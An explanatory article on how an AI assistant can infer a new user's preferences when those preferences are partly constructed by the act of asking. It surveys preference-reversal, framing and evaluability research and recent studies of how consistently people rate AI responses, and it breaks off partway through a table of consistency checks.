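# Inferring a new user's values when preferences are constructed during elicitation

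## What it means to learn a new user's values from scratch

Preference elicitation means drawing out what a person wants through questions, ratings, comparisons or interviews. Economists, pollsters and doctors did it long before AI assistants. Assistants now do it because different users can need very different responses to the same request, and an assistant has no record of a new user's preferences. Engineers call this a cold start.

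A woman opens an AI assistant for the first time, pastes in a draft of a personal essay and asks for feedback. The opening is good, but the middle does not hold together. The assistant could start with the problem or with what works. Its verdict should be the same either way, since under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, a model should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". But the assistant still has to decide how blunt to be, and some writers stop reading after a harsh first line, while others distrust any critique that begins with praise. Company rules give less guidance on this than they once did. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI has cut most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should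 behave, and wants style to follow users' preferences more closely.

A response that misjudges the user can be unhelpful as well as hurtful. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two people asking how best to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, while a patient with no medical background wants simple steps in plain language. The ideal answer for either would hinder the other, and neither will volunteer the information needed to tell them apart. This cold-start problem also affects long-standing users whenever a task depends on something earlier conversations didn't cover. An assistant that has helped someone with spreadsheets for a year may still know little about how to handle their personal essay.

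### Where the evidence can come from

Data from other people is the easiest information to get about a new user's values. A system can start from population averages and from patterns across users. For instance, Bose and colleagues note that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. But a response fitted to the average fails people who differ from it. If half of all writers want blunt criticism and half want gentle criticism, a critique in between may suit nobody.

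The assistant can also ask users about their preferences. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products recommends keeping these question sessions short, making them optional if possible, and using them when other solutions to a cold start have failed, because questions distract people from what they came to do. Anthropic lists needless clarifying questions on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying. Asking can also make the response worse. In an evaluation cited by Bose and colleagues, 29 percent of models' attempts to elicit preferences led to a response that matched the user less well than a generic one.

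Users need less skill at describing what they want when they can compare examples. The assistant writes a blunt version and a gentle version of the same comment on a paragraph, and the writer picks the one she would rather receive. Developers use the same format on a large scale to train language models on human judgments.

The writer's behaviour may also provide evidence of her values, as when she asks for a softer version, ignores every compliment, or swears cheerfully about her own prose. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised Model Spec has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the advice as using the history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override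 the details of a request. For a new user, that history consists of one message and one draft.

Economists separate stated preferences (what people say they want) from revealed preferences (what their choices imply). An assistant collects both when it asks a writer a question and then watches what the writer does with the comments, and the two may not match.

### Values, preferences and frames

A preference ranks options. For example, a writer might prefer blunt comments to gentle ones on a particular draft. A value is something she cares about across many situations, such as becoming a better writer or keeping her confidence. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values.

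The same value can lead to different preferences. Two writers could both want to improve, but one might ask for harsh feedback because she thinks it works, while the other avoids it because her last harsh review stopped her writing for a year. So even a sincere answer about bluntness is weak evidence about values. This matters because developers want models to infer values from what users say. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that understand human intentions and values as well as the specific instructions they receive. The same Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants.

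Every question also has a frame, which consists of features such as wording, order and response format that can change while the options stay the same. "Should I be blunt?" and "Should I be harsh?" may offer the writer the same two kinds of comment. The assistant could also ask the writer to choose between two sample comments or to rate each from 1 to 10. Standard theories of rational choice assume that such differences do not matter. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) divides this assumption in two. Description invariance means that a person's preferences do not depend on how the options are described, and procedure invariance means that they do not depend on the method of asking.

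Slovic illustrates procedure invariance with weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or put each in turn on a sliding scale and compare the readings. Both procedures give the same order. Choosing between two comments is like using the pan balance, and rating them one at a time is like using the sliding scale. If procedure invariance holds, a writer who picks the blunt comment will also give it the higher rating. Psychologists have found many cases, known as preference reversals, in which people choose one option but give the other a higher rating or price.

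Slovic points out that a person's preferences can't be represented as the maximization of utility, a single measure of how much each option is worth to her, unless they are stable across equivalent descriptions and elicitation procedures. Yet many machine-learning methods try to recover hidden utilities from choices. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues say that people's choices are hard to model accurately because of the ways they contrast and evaluate options.

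### Prior and posterior

The usual machinery for learning about a new user is Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of writers want blunt feedback. That figure is the system's prior for a new writer, its probability before it sees any answer. The assistant asks "Should I be blunt?" and assumes that 80 percent of the people who want bluntness will say yes, along with 20 percent of those who do not. She says yes. Of every 100 writers, 24 want bluntness and say yes, and 14 do not want it and say yes anyway. The chance that she belongs to the 24 is

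P(wants blunt | yes) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

This 63 percent is the posterior, the system's probability after the answer, and it becomes the prior for the next question. In general, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability that a given kind of person would give that answer. Bose and colleagues apply this rule after every reply, but they replace the two kinds of writer with a hidden variable that represents the user as a whole. Because preferences correlate, an answer about one topic also shifts the probabilities for topics the system hasn't asked about.

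The arithmetic is uncontroversial. The 80 and 20 percent are another matter, because they contain a theory of what an answer reports.

### Three umpires

Slovic opens his review with a baseball story from a 1990 article by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. Three umpires explain how they call pitches. One says he calls them as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

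One view is that values exist the way body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, possibly with some bias. The writer's "be blunt" is then an imperfect measurement, which the assistant can improve by asking several times and correcting for any known error. A second view is that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table, so asking the writer once how blunt to be is enough. A third view is that people construct their values when asked, so the writer wanted no particular amount of bluntness until the assistant brought it up. More questions will then produce more answers, but their average will reflect the questions as well as the writer. Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted this third view best. Slovic agrees, at least for complex choices, where he says people do not read their preferences off some "master list".

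No single account of preferences has to fit every answer. In *Position*, a paper on the human ratings used to train language models, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place answers on a spectrum from strong signal to none. Suppose the writer types "be blunt". She may have worked with editors for twenty years and always wanted it straight, so her preference is settled and she would say the same next month. She may only lean that way and take the blunt comment in three cases out of four, which Ghafouri and colleagues count as a measurable weak preference that a model can defensibly learn from. She may never have thought about it, and have put together a reply on the spot from a wish to improve, a memory of a teacher and the sound of the word "blunt". Such a constructed preference still carries some information about what she weighs, though it may not carry over to the next occasion. Or she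 may have no view at all and have typed something because the assistant asked. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, and it carries no information about her values.

All four look the same on the screen. Ghafouri and colleagues write that settled preferences tend to stay the same across months and equivalent wordings, predict what people actually choose, and fit with the person's related attitudes. A system in a cold start has only one answer, so it can't check any of this. Even repeated questions would miss a consistent misunderstanding. If the writer takes "blunt" to mean "brief", she may answer every question consistently, but about brevity instead of bluntness.

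### Two meanings of "constructed"

The word "constructed" can cause confusion because it has two senses, which Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) separate in *Values and preferences*. In the first sense, a preference is constructed if it changes with context. They argue that preferences are always constructed in this sense, since context influences nearly every part of judgment and choice. In the second sense, a preference is constructed if the person calculates it while choosing. Many preferences are constructed in this way too, to a degree that depends on the person's goals, mental limits and experience.

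A person's preference about feedback on a draft can depend on context without being constructed when the question is asked. A veteran journalist may want her news copy criticized harshly and her eulogy for a friend handled gently. She has to work out very little when asked, because she has known both things about herself for years. A first-time writer may have to work out nearly everything. An assistant ought to learn variation like the journalist's, but not variation that follows the surface wording or the order of presentation. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that standard models of variable choice do not separate these two kinds of variation.

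### When the method learns its own question

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein wrote in *Knowing What You Want* (1988, first published in 1980) that researchers who study values take it on faith that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questioning is a neutral way to bring them out. When people do not know what they want, questioning is no longer neutral, and the method shapes their answers. A question can confuse them, which adds random error, or hint at a correct reply, which adds systematic error. It can also make a vague opinion look clear and extreme. For example, a writer with no strong feelings might move a slider to 9 only because they were given a slider.

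Suppose "blunt" sounds brave and grown-up, so 80 percent of all writers say yes to it, whatever they would want once the comments arrived. A yes then carries no information, and the correct posterior is still 30 percent. A system that still assumes a yes from 80 percent of writers who want blunt comments and 20 percent of those who don't moves to 63 percent. A second yes, to a question with the same slant, moves it to 87 percent. Random noise would tend to average out over many questions, but a slant shared by all the questions accumulates, and the system grows more confident with each answer. It has mostly measured an elicitation artifact, the part of an answer that comes from the frame and would change if the frame did. If the assistant then saves the result, the error can persist after the conversation ends.

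Cold-start methods tend to assume that a new user already has preferences to discover. Bose and colleagues model the user as a hidden "true" profile that the questions gradually uncover, and they test their method on simulated users whose preferences the benchmark supplies. A real person may not have such a profile before the questions begin.

This does not mean that all preferences are arbitrary. Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Ghafouri and colleagues expect many ratings to reflect stable preferences when one AI response is clearly better than the other. The writer will presumably prefer feedback on her own essay to feedback on somebody else's, however the assistant asks. Some researchers, including Itamar Simonson, think the case for construction has gone too far. *The Synthesis of Preference*,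 a reply to Simonson, acknowledges that he raises important points and calls for research that combines constructed and inherent preferences.

There is also evidence that what a person values can stay fixed while her answers change. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues had people choose between apartments and also rate how attractive they were, then studied cases where the choices and ratings disagreed. They explain these reversals by a change in weights or strategy. The attribute a person thinks more important counts for more when she chooses than when she rates, but what each attribute is worth to her can stay constant. Likewise, the writer might care about learning and encouragement to the same degree in both tasks, yet seem to want tougher feedback when she has to pick one comment than when she rates both. Mellers and colleagues needed an appropriate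 model of how each task changes the answer to recover those steadier values, and an assistant that has only been told "be blunt" does not have one.

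## Why the way a question is asked changes the answer

Some of the best evidence that the way a question is asked can change the answer comes from studies of gambling. In the late 1960s the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people who put a price on a bet focus mostly on the amounts of money, while people who choose between bets focus mostly on the odds. They reasoned that they could therefore design two bets so that the same person would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

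### The safe bet and the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this idea with pairs such as:

- a safe bet, with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Across six pairs, they chose the safe bet 51 percent of the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88 percent of the time. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students (73 percent) later asked more for the long shot.

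In one of two further experiments, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept. In the other, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions. A roulette wheel generated an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he sold the bet for the offered amount, and otherwise he played it. His price didn't affect the offer, so he had no reason to exaggerate.

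| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary selling prices | 83% of safe-bet choices | 6% of long-shot choices |
| 66 students, imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real play | 56% | 11% |

Indifference does not explain the reversals. Students in the first experiment rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and those ratings were as high when they later reversed as when they stayed consistent.

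Random errors do not explain these reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which a person truly prefers the safe bet with the same probability p in both tasks, but misreports that preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under those assumptions, the frequencies of the four possible combinations of choice and price determine p(1 − p). This value cannot exceed 0.25 whatever the error rates, but the three experiments gave values from 0.27 to 0.315.

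Someone whose preferences reverse in this way could lose points repeatedly. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, a student had three times chosen a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. Yet his final prices were 400 points for the first bet and 550 for the second. An experimenter could sell him the second bet for 550, let him trade it for the first, buy that back for 400, and repeat the cycle, gaining 150 points each time. The researchers interviewed eleven students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this "money pump". The other two refused and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

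### Economists try to make it go away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that these results threatened the theory of choice their field relied on. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they tried to discredit the results, at least as applied to economics. Slovic recounts that they worked from a list of thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, including that the experimenters were psychologists and might have made participants behave peculiarly. Grether and Plott paid special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for income and order effects, tested whether people were asking high prices out of a habit of bargaining, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained.

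Other researchers tried harder to eliminate preference reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the payoffs and made one bet in a pair worth more than the other. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of the participants, increased the possible losses, and found a somewhat lower rate of reversals than Grether and Plott had. But reversals persisted in both studies. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino and found reversals there too. For one typical pair, 87 percent of the patrons who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the other.

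### Circular preferences or faulty prices

A reversal could mean that a person's preferences are intransitive, like those of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. It could also mean that the preferences are transitive but that pricing the options and choosing between them produce different rankings, which is a failure of procedure invariance.

A reversal alone can't settle the matter. Suppose that prices are faithful, so that a person is indifferent between each bet and the price she puts on it. Write S and L for the safe bet and the long shot, C(S) and C(L) for their prices, ≻ for "is preferred to" and ~ for "is as good as". Someone who reverses then has

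C(S) ~ S ≻ L ~ C(L) ≻ C(S),

where the last step holds because C(L) is more money. The chain ends where it began, so faithful prices imply circular preferences. To avoid the circle, one has to give up the assumption that the prices are faithful.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) found a way to tell the two apart, which Slovic describes in his review. They added a sum of cash between the two prices and asked people to choose between the cash and each bet. Suppose that a person prefers the safe bet but prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $6.50. The experimenter offers $5:

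| $5 or the long shot? | $5 or the safe bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Circular preferences |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| $5 | Safe bet | She did both |

In the second row, for instance, she values the long shot at $6.50 but then chooses $5 over it. People in the study reversed at the usual rate of 40 to 50 percent. Of those reversals, 10 percent were circular and the other 90 percent violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

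"Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to be consistent with the choice. Slovic warns that the term does not imply that the choice shows the true preference and the price is biased. A system that collected both answers could detect the disagreement but could not determine which answer to store.

### Why prices follow payoffs

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the high prices by how people work them out. Someone pricing the long shot starts with the $16 she could win, because it is already in dollars. She then adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, but a 33 percent chance is hard to translate into dollars, so her adjustment is rough and too small. The same shortcut causes little error with the safe bet, since $4 is already close to what the bet is worth. In the first experiment, prices for safe bets averaged 7 cents below the expected payoff, and prices for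 long shots averaged $3.56 above it. One student admitted that he had looked at the odds while choosing and at the points while bidding.

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky later generalized this into the scale compatibility hypothesis: an attribute gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. They gave two reasons. Converting one scale into another takes effort and introduces errors, which can reduce the weight of the attribute that needs converting. The form of the answer also draws attention to attributes that match it.

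If prices favor long shots because prices and payoffs are both in dollars, bets with nonmonetary prizes should cause fewer reversals. When the prizes were things like a week's movie pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. The effect should also appear without gambling, as long as one attribute is money. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74 percent of the time, yet 75 percent of the time they put a higher cash price on the later one. Schkade and Johnson tracked what people looked at on a computer screen and found that those who reversed had spent a larger share of their time on payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

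Compatibility cannot be the whole explanation, since a quarter of the answers still reversed when the prizes were not money.

### Choosing and matching

The way a question is asked can also change the reasons people rely on. When people chose between two highway safety programs, 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. In a matching task, other groups saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Anyone who said the program that saved more lives would have to cost less than it did implicitly preferred the cheaper one. By that test, only 4 percent favored the program that saved more lives.

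Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), used the term "prominence effect" for the finding that the more important attribute counts for more in choosing than in matching. A person who is choosing can pick the option that is better on the attribute that matters most, which is easy to do and to defend. Matching requires her to say exactly how much of one attribute is worth a given amount of another.

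Their contingent weighting model puts this into a formula. When an option has attributes x₁ and x₂, its value in task t is

V(x) = αₜ f(x₁) + βₜ g(x₂).

The functions f and g measure how good each attribute is, and they stay the same across tasks. The weights αₜ and βₜ depend on the task. If x₁ is the prominent attribute, the ratio αₜ/βₜ is larger in choosing than in matching.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant offers the writer two reviews of her essay. The thorough review catches 18 problems and takes 40 minutes to read. The quick one catches 12 and takes 10 minutes. She cares most about the problems. When she chooses, catching a problem is worth 6 minutes of her time:

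- thorough: 18 × 6 − 40 = 68
- quick: 12 × 6 − 10 = 62

She picks the thorough review. The assistant could instead hide the 40 minutes and ask how long the thorough review would have to take for her to like both equally. She now weighs problems and time more evenly, so a problem is worth only 4 minutes to her. The quick review scores 12 × 4 − 10 = 38, and the thorough one matches it when 18 × 4 − m = 38, which gives m = 34. She answers "34 minutes". The thorough review actually takes 40, so the assistant concludes that she prefers the quick one. Both of her answers are sincere, and the assistant could not have detected the conflict from either one alone.

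In this example, the writer's preference reverses because the exchange rate between problems and minutes changes with the task. The highway experiment could not show that any individual had reversed, because different people did each task. An earlier study by Slovic comes closer to showing this. He had participants adjust pairs of options until they were equal in value, then choose between them in a later session. If the options had been equal, the choices should have split at random, but people tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute.

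In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that people most favored the option that was better on the more important attribute when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one option. They favored it least when they adjusted one option to match the other or gave a cash value. Their results suggest that ratings, which assistants often ask for, fall in between.

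Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) reported data on risky options that did not fit the model in which the task shifts only the weights people give to attributes. They argued that the task changes the rule by which people combine the attributes. A system that corrects for how a question is asked could learn a conversion rate between ratings and choices if only the weights shift, but it needs a separate model of each task if people switch rules.

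The reasons people can give for an option also seem to affect their answers. In a study described in Slovic's review, Irwin and colleagues asked people about cleaner air and a better computer. People tended to choose the air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41 percent reversed their preference between choosing and pricing. The researchers had predicted this because people look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. A user who picks the more virtuous of two responses may likewise be choosing the one that is easier to justify.

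### One option at a time

In the gambling experiments, people chose between bets shown side by side but priced them one at a time, so both the task and the presentation changed. A student in the 1971 study explained that his view of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the answer scale constant to isolate the effect of seeing options together or alone. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, undamaged dictionary offered more on average.

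Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is plainly a defect. A person who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the cover's condition. Once she sees both, she can compare the number of entries, and that difference can outweigh the tear.

He tested this on another 112 students, who set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the required language, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The students said they had a clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the program counts meant. As predicted, the experienced programmer got the higher salary when students saw both candidates, and the one with the high grades got the higher salary when they saw only one.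 In each study one half of the pattern was statistically weak, but the reversal as a whole was strong.

Evaluating options separately can even make people value a better option less. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinnerware set judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favorably than one with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets together, they preferred the larger one. A review by Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein found such reversals in many studies.

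This account may also explain part of the original reversal. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports experiments that varied both the response mode (choosing or pricing) and whether people evaluated the gambles separately or jointly. In both response modes, people favored the long shots when they evaluated the gambles separately and the safer bets when they evaluated them jointly. These results suggest that whether people compared the gambles mattered more than the response mode. But this account can't explain the effect of replacing money with dinners and movie passes, so both mechanisms probably contribute.

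For the writer, encouragement may be easy to judge in a single comment while depth is not. She may rate a shallow but warm comment highly, then drop it as soon as a more penetrating one appears beside it. (How often people's ratings and rankings of AI responses conflict is a matter for the next section.)

### Gains, losses and the order of thoughts

Changing only the description of the options can also change people's choices, just as changing the task or the set of options did in the earlier cases. In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another group chooses between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies. Both versions describe the same options, but most people choose the certain outcome in the first and the gamble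 in the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this reversal by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit matters less than the one before. Suppose the felt value of an outcome is the square root of the number of lives saved, or minus the square root of the number lost. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200 ≈ 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the certain option looks better. In the other version, 400 certain deaths are worth −√400 = −20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth two-thirds of −√600, or about −16.3, so the gamble looks better. Tversky and Kahneman also proposed that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which would help explain why they usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it.

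Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) attributed that gap to memory instead. In their account, called query theory, a person decides what something is worth by asking herself a series of smaller questions and answering each from memory. The reasons she recalls first make later ones harder to retrieve. Someone selling a mug begins with reasons to keep it, so reasons to prefer the money come less easily, while someone who does not own the mug begins with reasons to prefer the money. When the researchers had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the gap between owners and non-owners largely disappeared.

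Query theory suggests how the order of an assistant's questions could affect the answers. If the assistant asks the writer about her worst experience of criticism before asking how blunt it should be, she already has reasons for gentleness in mind. If it first asks what she hopes to publish, she may start with reasons for bluntness.

### Does practice reveal what people really want?

Plott, who had failed with Grether to eliminate reversals, later defended the idea of stable preferences. His discovered preference hypothesis (1996) is that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. Their first answer to an unfamiliar question may be impulsive and easily swayed, but with experience their answers should settle on the preference they already had.

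Market experiments give this idea some support. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, compared markets with other settings and varied the incentives, repetition and feedback. Slovic says that they and another team, Chu and Chu, finally eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether only with reducing reversals. In repeated auctions, prices from the opening rounds tend to produce the usual reversals, while closing prices produce much smaller ones in dollar terms.

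Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Knez and Smith let participants trade bets in an experimental market and still saw reversals. In some experiments, people still contradicted themselves after repetition and feedback, but about equally in both directions, so practice had apparently removed the systematic bias but not the random error. Participants may also become more consistent without learning anything about their own tastes. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that bids in repeated auctions moved toward the price that the market had just produced, and someone who copies the last price will look more consistent. Penalties raise a similar doubt, because a person can learn to make her two answers agree without learning which one was right. Such consistency can also develop from an arbitrary starting point, as a later section on lasting profiles explains.

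Simonson defended stable preferences differently in 2008. He argued that in experiments on construction, people mostly trade off a few known attributes across a small set of options, which is where context has the most influence. He held that people also have inherent preferences, dispositions to like or dislike things, which can lie dormant until the person encounters the thing. A writer who has never had an editor go through her work line by line may love it from the first page. On Simonson's view, her liking does not depend on how anyone asked, though no question could have drawn it out beforehand. His argument limits what the gambling experiments prove, but inherent preferences are hard to identify in practice. A strong first reaction may be an inherent preference or another product of the moment, and one would have to see whether it persists in other contexts to know.

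### When the question matters most

These experiments suggest that the way a question is asked affects the answer most when the options are unfamiliar, their attributes conflict and the person gets no feedback. Conflict matters because weighting the attributes differently can't reverse a preference for an option that is better in every respect. But when each person sees only one option, the better one can still be valued less, as happened with the broken dinnerware in Hsee's study. A new user asked how blunt an assistant should be often meets all three conditions. She doesn't know what its criticism is like, she wants both honesty and encouragement, and she hasn't seen what her answer will lead to.

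People with more experience can be harder to sway. Wallimann, Sticher and Weibel (2026), in *Does fare communication format matter?*, asked 1,082 Swiss public transport passengers to choose between alternatives to trips they had recently taken. The researchers randomly assigned them to see fares as amounts in francs, as differences in francs from the actual fare, or as percentage differences. They expected the last two formats to make passengers more sensitive to price, partly because of Hsee's work, but found no significant effect overall. For cheap trips, however, percentages made passengers considerably more sensitive to price. Percentages also made passengers more sensitive to small price gaps and less sensitive to large ones. Familiarity may explain why the average effect was so small, though the experiment had no group of inexperienced passengers for comparison.

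### Framing in a conversation with a chatbot

Most of this research used questionnaires or laboratory tasks. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested six standard decision problems in a chatbot with 1,648 people. Three problems tested framing. One was a version of the disease problem, another gave the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes, and a third offered a choice between public transit and a car, with or without a message about sustainability. The other three, about a budget, an investment and a job offer, tested whether people favor an option more when it is described as the current arrangement. Participants showed both effects.

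The researchers also varied the conversation in which a chatbot asked about people's preferences before each problem. In the simple version, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the complex version, it described a series of musical artists in relation to one another, asked which the person preferred and why, and told them to remember details for later. People found the complex conversation more mentally demanding, and it strengthened the biases in some problems. A long and tiring round of questions could therefore make a user's next answer depend more on how the question is worded.

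The study is limited as evidence about assistants because its chatbot followed a script and no participant was telling it how to behave toward them. The transit problem is also a doubtful test of framing, since a message about sustainability gives people a new reason as well as a new description. Still, other work that Pilli and Nallur review suggests that the questioner can matter as well as the question. In one study, chatbots and robots were more persuasive than humans at nudging people toward ecological behavior.

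Pilli and Nallur then asked language models to predict each participant's choices from their demographics and the preceding conversation. Accuracy varied by problem, but including the conversation improved it significantly for several. Models from the GPT-4 family did best, ahead of GPT-5. Their predictions showed the same biases as the participants' choices, and these biases were also stronger after a demanding conversation. An assistant might therefore be able to estimate in advance how much its wording will change a user's answer.

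## How stable people's judgments of AI responses are

Most classic experiments on preference reversals used bets, household goods or policy problems. An assistant instead learns from the writer's reactions to its own text, such as a thumbs up on a comment, a choice between two versions or the reply "too harsh". Researchers have only recently begun to test how stable these reactions are.

Several of these studies used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries described what they wanted from an AI and then held up to seven conversations with language models. At the start of each conversation, the participant rated up to four answers to the same prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100.

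### Ratings against rankings

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study, tested whether people order AI responses the same way when they rate them as when they rank them. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model. Thirteen online workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared pairs of responses, picking the better one or calling them equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item, then turned the ratings into an order, treating equal ratings as a tie. A pair counted as consistent only if both methods favored the same response or both gave a tie.

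By this count, ratings and rankings disagreed on 59 percent of 500 pairs. (The paper's introduction puts the human figure at 58 percent, but its detailed results come to 59.4.) Most of the disagreements involved ties:

| Ratings and rankings | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two methods picked opposite winners on only one pair in seven. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one about two times in three. Overall, they agreed on 41 percent of pairs, only 8 points more than the 33 percent expected by chance from two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same mix of wins and ties.

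The 59 percent figure also doesn't show how often a person contradicts herself, because different people did the rating and the ranking. When Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's ranking with the majority of three others, they agreed only 63 percent of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Some of the 59 percent must therefore reflect differences between people. In another test, workers saw both responses together and rated each on the same scale used for the one-at-a-time ratings. The two sets of ratings ordered the responses differently on 58 percent of pairs. Hsee's work on separate and joint evaluation would predict some effect of this kind, but differences between raters could contribute here too.

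The choice of format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on ratings and another on rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by ranking, the system built on rankings beat the original model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the system built on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the system built on rankings gained 4.3 points and the system built on ratings gained 5.

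*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on individuals. It brought back 530 PRISM participants in 2025. Each person talked with four models side by side, then rated the four conversations from 0 to 100 and also ranked them. People ranked their highest-rated model first 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The ratings and rankings put any two models in the same order nearly 80 percent of the time. Behavioral signals, such as which model a person wrote to first or wrote to most, matched their stated favorite only 30 to 39 percent of the time.

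A person's ratings and rankings of AI responses mostly match when she gives both within minutes of each other, but in nearly a third of cases the response she rates highest is not the one she ranks first.

### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, for people who had unknowingly scored nearly the same item more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 were inconsistent in PluriHarms (36 percent).

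Both rates probably overstate the instability. The PRISM search matched only prompts, so the responses in a pair could differ. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had the same response, and only 44 had the same response from the same model. In the other pairs, a different score may have been fair. In PluriHarms, more than half of the 673 observations came from prompts that the researchers considered unequally harmful.

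A cleaner figure comes from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words. People scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Three pairs is a small sample, and the researchers had to decide for themselves which prompts were equivalent.

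### Four checks and four types of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks, which an assistant could adapt for the writer as follows:

| Check | What the assistant would do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Show her the same comment again next week | She had no real opinion of it |
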